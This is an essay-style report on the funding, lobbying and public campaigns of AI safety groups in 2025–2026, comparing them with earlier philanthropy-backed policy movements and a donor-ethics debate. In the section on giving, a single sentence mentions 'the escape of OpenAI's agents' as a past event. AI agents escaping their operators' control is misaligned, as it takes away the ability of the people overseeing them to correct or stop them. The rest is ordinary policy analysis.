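Humans First was part of a wider shift among safety groups toward appealing to the public. These groups had spent years training people for jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government. By April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, popular anger at AI companies had given them a new opportunity. Vael Gates had founded Humans in Control (2026) that January to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Its ultimate aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence had by then attracted 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

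None of these groups says it began street protests because of attacks on its donors. Still, open campaigning answers one complaint from 2023, that a few experts were influencing Congress out of public view. It also led to a new complaint, that the crowds were fake. Publishing the names of large donors would partly answer both.

The new lobbying arms and super PACs also have other causes. The Center for AI Safety took up lobbying in 2023 and 2024, when there was newly legislation to lobby on. Public First's election spending looks more like a response to Leading the Future's campaign funds than to criticism of philanthropy. Groups have continued to give quiet advice alongside the campaigns, and Horizon is still recruiting fellows for 2027.

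### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026, wants AI development paused and placed under public control. Several of its founding staff came from the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, with each organiser covering about a dozen. At that rate, nine organisers could cover 108 colleges for $18,000 a week, or less than $150,000 between the launch and the October walkouts. That is small next to the grants that safety-aligned funders make, but Irreplaceable names no donors, so outsiders cannot tell who paid.

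The group's ties to the Center for AI Safety are easier to establish. Ornstein, the Humans First organiser, became a strategist at Irreplaceable while working for the center. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told the effective altruism community that Irreplaceable had started at the center. Irreplaceable could be the progressive organisation that Humans First promised in April, though neither group seems to have confirmed this.

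A sceptic quoted by Protos called the campaign astroturfing, and Irreplaceable does not appear to have replied directly. On its careers page, Irreplaceable says it aims to amplify "everyday voices on AI" and build a movement strong enough to win federal laws that protect freedoms, share AI's economic benefits and prevent superintelligence. It also openly states its concern with extinction there, so students who read the page would know what they were supporting.

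The walkouts took place on 20 October. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, citing Irreplaceable, reported that more than 50 campuses were expected to take part, about half the original target. At Florida A&M University, the local group Dream Defenders organised the protest and focused on surveillance, and one student complained about AI that rejects job applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union demanded "schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

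The protesters had their own reasons to protest, and there is no evidence that anyone paid students to walk out. Unions and political parties pay organisers too. The stronger objection is that a student deciding whether to join can't find out whose campaign it is, because the names are missing.

### More money, and a more confident movement

The attacks did not visibly reduce giving. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, when the criticism was harshest. They might have grown faster without it, but the same events that provoked the attacks, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, also gave donors more reason to give. The groups harmed were small ones like The Midas Project, which had no large funder to protect them.

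Leaders of effective altruism sounded confident in autumn 2026. "We're on an up right now," Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in a report carried by Khaleej Times, citing attendance at a New York conference in October. Robinson saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement's ideas, which were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said effective altruism was now large enough to influence the world and that people were noticing. Singer wrote that he first thought the Pentagon's slogan against the movement was satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

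Advocates also found politicians easier to reach. The AI researcher Nate Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he described a meeting with one member of Congress that at least six others joined, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?"

Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, used the critics' own method against them in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the outcry that followed Coxon's resignation. He conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to spread warnings about AI, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

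## Earlier policy movements built by philanthropy

Open Philanthropy studied how earlier donors had built policy movements and published what it learned. It commissioned the historian Benjamin Soskis to review the subject and gave the Urban Institute a grant for histories of student movements, conservative giving to universities and the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Luke Muehlhauser, who later led its AI governance grants, looked for cases that resembled the tiny field of AI risk in 2016. He concluded in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that the obvious methods often work. Donors can build an academic field with fellowships, conferences and research centres, and a campaign with student clubs, local gatherings and popular media.

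Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, Horizon and the YouTube channels fit that list closely. So critics are right that Open Philanthropy set out to build a field, though it did little to hide the plan. Other donors had done the same for decades, with mixed results.

### The Olin Foundation and the law schools

Liberals dominated American law schools in the 1970s, and conservatives' first attempts to compete mostly failed. The political scientist Steven Teles describes this in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarises. Conservatives had set up regional law firms to fight test cases, but the local businessmen who backed them tended to drop their free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz urged conservative donors, in a report for the Scaife Foundation, to rely less on business, compete in the universities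 and wait for long-term results.

Law and economics, which studies the costs of legal rules and the incentives they create, developed at the University of Chicago from the 1940s. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money to teach economics to other professors and to judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his seminars, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal. The John M. Olin Foundation learned of the field from Manne and paid for programmes at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other leading law schools. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million for this work. Adjusted for inflation, that is about what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received in a single grant in 2025.

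Conservative students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s to hold debates and conferences, and several of the same foundations supported it. Connections among its members later helped Republican administrations find sympathetic judges and officials. According to Philanthropy Daily, the foundations' presidents stayed in their jobs for decades and gave small grants to many people, expecting most to fail.

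*How Effective Is Conservative Philanthropy?* (Schambra, 2006) describes countless books and articles that "breathlessly" tracked conservative funding and portrayed it as a conspiracy, much as critics of AI safety do now. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System* recounts that the Olin Foundation also paid for sitting judges to spend weekends at resorts, where economists lectured to them. The publicity did the movement little visible harm. Open Society Foundations notes that Olin spent all its money and closed in 2005, but by then universities housed the law-and-economics centres and the Federalist Society had a large membership.

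Muehlhauser doubts that every cause could copy this success. The wider free-market movement, which he was writing about, had natural donors because its ideas tended to benefit large companies and rich people.

### Arms control and the Nunn-Lugar programme

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, started a programme to prevent nuclear war in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation followed a year later. They funded research at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. By 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes the expert groups it funded as the groundwork for what came next. Ashton Carter of Harvard led one group's study of how the Soviet Union could lose control of its weapons.

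On 13 November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a plan to help the Soviet Union, partly because their colleagues saw it as foreign aid. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reconstructs what happened next:

- **19 November:** Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter stays behind to draft a bill with their staff.
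- **21 November:** Carter repeats the briefing for a group of 16 senators, who support a $500 million programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons.
- **The following week:** The Senate passes the plan by 86 votes to 8.

By 2009 the programme had eliminated more than 7,500 warheads. Foundation money helped shape the law, since it supported an expert who helped to write the bill. Its effect on whether Congress acted is less certain, because Nunn had worried about the weapons for months, his staff were working on a similar plan, and Soviet visitors were asking for help. Soskis thinks that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without Carter's study, but almost certainly not as fast. The opposition Soskis describes was to foreign aid, not to who had paid for the research.

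The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $550 million for nuclear work from 1984, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, its evaluators found in 2020 that grantees had done useful work but that the foundation could not expect to reach its main goals, such as an agreement by 2030 on material for making weapons. MacArthur stopped its nuclear funding at the end of 2023. By its own estimate, it had been supplying about 45% of philanthropic money for nuclear groups. The Arms Control Association got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, according to the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The association reasonably asked why the foundation had not chosen goals it could reach.

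Carnegie is now the largest funder of nuclear security. In January 2026 it announced $8.2 million in grants. Some were made with a new consortium that includes Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)).

### The Common Core

In the summer of 2008, two education advocates asked Bill and Melinda Gates to pay for school standards that states would share. American states set their own standards, and attempts to create national ones had failed since the 1950s. The Gates Foundation agreed and spent more than $200 million, according to Lyndsey Layton's Washington Post investigation, *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*, reprinted in Portside. Within two years, 45 states had adopted the Common Core, a list of the reading and mathematics skills that children should have at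 each grade.

The Gates Foundation paid to develop the standards and to promote them. It gave grants to the two big teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce and think tanks on the left and right. The Hunt Institute, which received more than $5 million, coordinated over a dozen groups, many of which the foundation also funded. A foundation official directed the groups' weekly calls, where they discussed which states were wavering and who should testify. In Kentucky, the first state to adopt the standards, a business group used part of a $476,553 grant to prepare facts that employers could put in pay envelopes.

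Critics of the "doomer-industrial complex" have looked for similar evidence of a funder's employee directing a joint campaign by groups that seemed independent, but have not yet found it. Even in this case, the evidence shows coordination more clearly than it shows purchased opinions. Walsh (2014), in *The Washington Post's 'Tense' Talk With Bill Gates on Common Core*, complained that Layton hinted at paid-for research but did not pursue the question. Gates told Layton that his foundation paid people to study ideas, not to endorse them.

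The Obama administration, which had hired several people from the foundation, also encouraged states to adopt the Common Core by holding a $4.3 billion grant contest that favoured states with high standards. In many states no elected legislator voted on it, and Kentucky adopted the standards before the final draft was public.

Few people objected to the Common Core at first because few had noticed it. By 2013 conservatives were attacking the standards as federal intrusion and calling them "Obamacore". Teachers complained that they lacked materials and training, and they were angriest where states used the new test scores to evaluate them. Critics also suspected that Microsoft would profit, which Gates denied. Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma had pulled out by June 2014, leaving 42 states, according to WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014). Education Week (2016) reported that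 two years later the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, admitted that the foundation had underestimated the work and missed an early chance to involve teachers and parents.

### Tobacco control

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which specialises in health, joined a campaign against smoking that was already decades old. Smoking had been falling since the 1960s. Bridgespan's *Audacious Philanthropy* recounts that non-smokers' rights groups, funded mostly by ordinary citizens, had campaigned for local restrictions, and that more than 500 towns and cities had passed them by 1992.

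The foundation spent nearly $700 million between 1991 and 2009, according to Soskis's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (Open Philanthropy, 2013). Some of its researchers showed that higher prices discouraged young people from smoking. Others helped the Food and Drug Administration argue that nicotine was a drug, and the agency cited six of the foundation's studies in 1996. The largest programme, at $99 million, supported state coalitions that pushed for taxes and smoking bans. By the time it ended, more than 30 states had raised cigarette taxes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*.

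No one knows how much of this would have happened anyway. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) acknowledges that independent evaluators concluded they could not determine the foundation's share of the credit. In 2003, the foundation decided to wind down its tobacco work and turn to obesity. The laws mostly lasted, but the local coalitions tended to fade once the grants stopped, and smoking rates levelled off between 2004 and 2009.

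The backlash came mainly from the tobacco industry. Companies and their allies complained to American authorities that advocates had lobbied illegally or mishandled money, according to the review *Intimidation against advocates and researchers*. OpenAI's subpoenas later put similar pressure on its critics.

### How AI safety compares

| Movement | Before the large donors | Public support | Where the money came from | After exposure or a donor's exit |
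|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative legal movement | Scholars at Chicago | Students and lawyers | A few foundations and some companies | Survived both |
| Arms control | Scientists and peace activists | Some, but experts drove the 1991 law | A few foundations | Lost its largest funder and shrank |
| Common Core | Education officials | Little until the backlash | One foundation above all, then government | Lost three states by mid-2014 |
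| Tobacco control | Health charities and citizens' groups | Broad | One large foundation, charities and government | Laws stayed, coalitions faded |
| AI safety | Researchers and an online community | Small at first, now growing | One couple above all | Kept growing after FTX collapsed and under later attacks |

AI safety most resembles arms control, where a few donors supported experts for years before officials wanted their expertise. AI safety funding is much larger, though. Safety-aligned funders gave about as much in 2025 as the MacArthur Foundation gave for nuclear work over four decades, before adjusting for inflation.

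In several successful cases, donors had funded experts before an outside event made their work useful. Carter's study was ready when the Soviet Union broke up. Muehlhauser describes a similar case in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine. Donors and other funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it in the late 1960s and 1970s, while most doctors neglected the subject. When courts and government commissions needed advice, they turned to the new bioethicists. CSET was in much the same position when ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject. In such cases, donors can strongly influence the details of a policy without having created the demand for it.

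Public concern about an issue can also grow without large donors. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who chose pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave many environmental groups their first funding but had little to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day. This is one more reason to doubt that grants explain the recent rise in worry about AI.

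Large donors can cause trouble even in a movement with public support. The political scientist Kristin Goss, who had written a book about America's "missing" gun-control movement, told Slate (2016) that mass shootings and money from Michael Bloomberg and others had revived it. But Everytown, the group Bloomberg backs, has nearly three times the revenue of any other in the field. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun Violence Prevention Movement* reports that some advocates privately find Everytown's influence suffocating.

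Depending on one donor is more dangerous for AI groups than for most of these movements. The Arms Control Association had to replace a quarter of its budget when MacArthur withdrew. The Center for AI Safety, which once relied almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, might not have survived a similar decision by Moskovitz and Tuna. New donors from Anthropic could reduce this risk, but their shares in the company may make them as unreliable as the businessmen Horowitz warned about in 1980.

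None of the four earlier movements depended as heavily as AI policy groups do on money from the industry it wanted to regulate. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's wealth came from Johnson & Johnson, which does not sell cigarettes. Gates is the closest parallel because his fortune came from Microsoft, but the Common Core regulated schools, not software companies.

The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI. By 1991, doctors had decades of data on smoking and cancer. Everybody agreed that the Soviet warheads existed, though they disagreed about how likely one was to go missing. Experts still dispute whether AI could cause extinction. Success would also be harder to measure, since a government can count smokers and dismantled warheads but not catastrophes that never happened. MacArthur gave up after deciding that its goals were out of reach, but donors to AI safety may never know how close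 they are to their own goals.

### Should donors try to change policy at all?

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power, because it uses private assets to gain public influence. Taxpayers subsidise it, and voters can't remove a donor whose ideas turn out badly. He debated this with Alexander Berger in July 2026, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. (Coefficient Giving helps fund the magazine, and Reich used to sit on GiveWell's board.)

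Reich thinks such power can be justified if donors pay for long experiments that governments and companies won't attempt. When an experiment works, the donor should present it to the public, usually through a legislature, which can adopt or reject it. He calls this an audition for legitimacy. He thinks the danger of rule by the rich grows as donors try to change policy directly, but he accepts some of this work if the public or its representatives make the final decision.

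Nunn-Lugar passes this test fairly well, because senators heard the experts' case and voted on it. The Common Core does poorly on it. Sarah Reckhow, who studies philanthropy and education, told Layton that foundations usually pay for a small trial and let outsiders evaluate it before promoting the idea. Gates paid for the standards and their promotion at the same time, and many states adopted them without a legislative vote. The judges' seminars are also hard to defend on Reich's terms, since federal judges serve for life and voters had no say in what the seminars taught.

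California's SB 1047 was judged openly, since its sponsors were public and elected officials made the final decision. The Horizon fellowship is harder to justify, because donors pay for some of the staff who advise legislators on policy proposals.

Reich's test also suits schools better than catastrophes, because nobody can run a trial of preventing extinction and show legislators the result. Donors can still test parts of a policy, such as whether outside evaluators catch dangerous behaviour that a developer missed. Reich says that bets on events 300 years away are mostly guesswork. This is a good objection to some longtermist arguments, but a weak one to rules for models that companies plan to release next year.

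Berger starts from the freedom of the individual. He sees a billionaire's gift and a gift of a few hundred dollars as the same kind of act, an attempt to improve the world according to the giver's own values. He thinks Reich demands too much public justification for it. His best examples are people whom neither elections nor markets serve. Children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections or pay enough to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it had more homes can't vote in its council elections. Reich replied that having moral convictions does not entitle anyone to tax relief for expressing them. Berger did not defend all of that relief, and pointed out that donors in the top tax bracket get a large subsidy while many ordinary donors get none.

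Berger's view implies that donors may pay for policy advocacy on behalf of future generations, who can't speak for themselves. It doesn't entitle donors to the laws they want, because elected representatives still have to vote for them. Berger's case for "non-majoritarian" giving therefore supports open persuasion much more strongly than quiet influence over officials.

That defence, which is about neglected minorities, may also apply less to AI safety now that most Americans share some of the movement's fear of extinction. Supporters can still argue that a worried majority needs paid experts and organisers to match the companies' lobbyists, but that argument is about unequal resources.

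Reich's complaint about subsidies applies to grants for think tanks but not to super PAC donations, which are not tax-deductible. Those donations use political power more directly, and Reich classes partisan spending as political giving instead of philanthropy. Berger's argument from freedom also applies to donors he disagrees with. Anyone who uses it to defend Moskovitz's grants would also have to accept Olin's seminars for judges and Koch's support for groups that oppose AI regulation.
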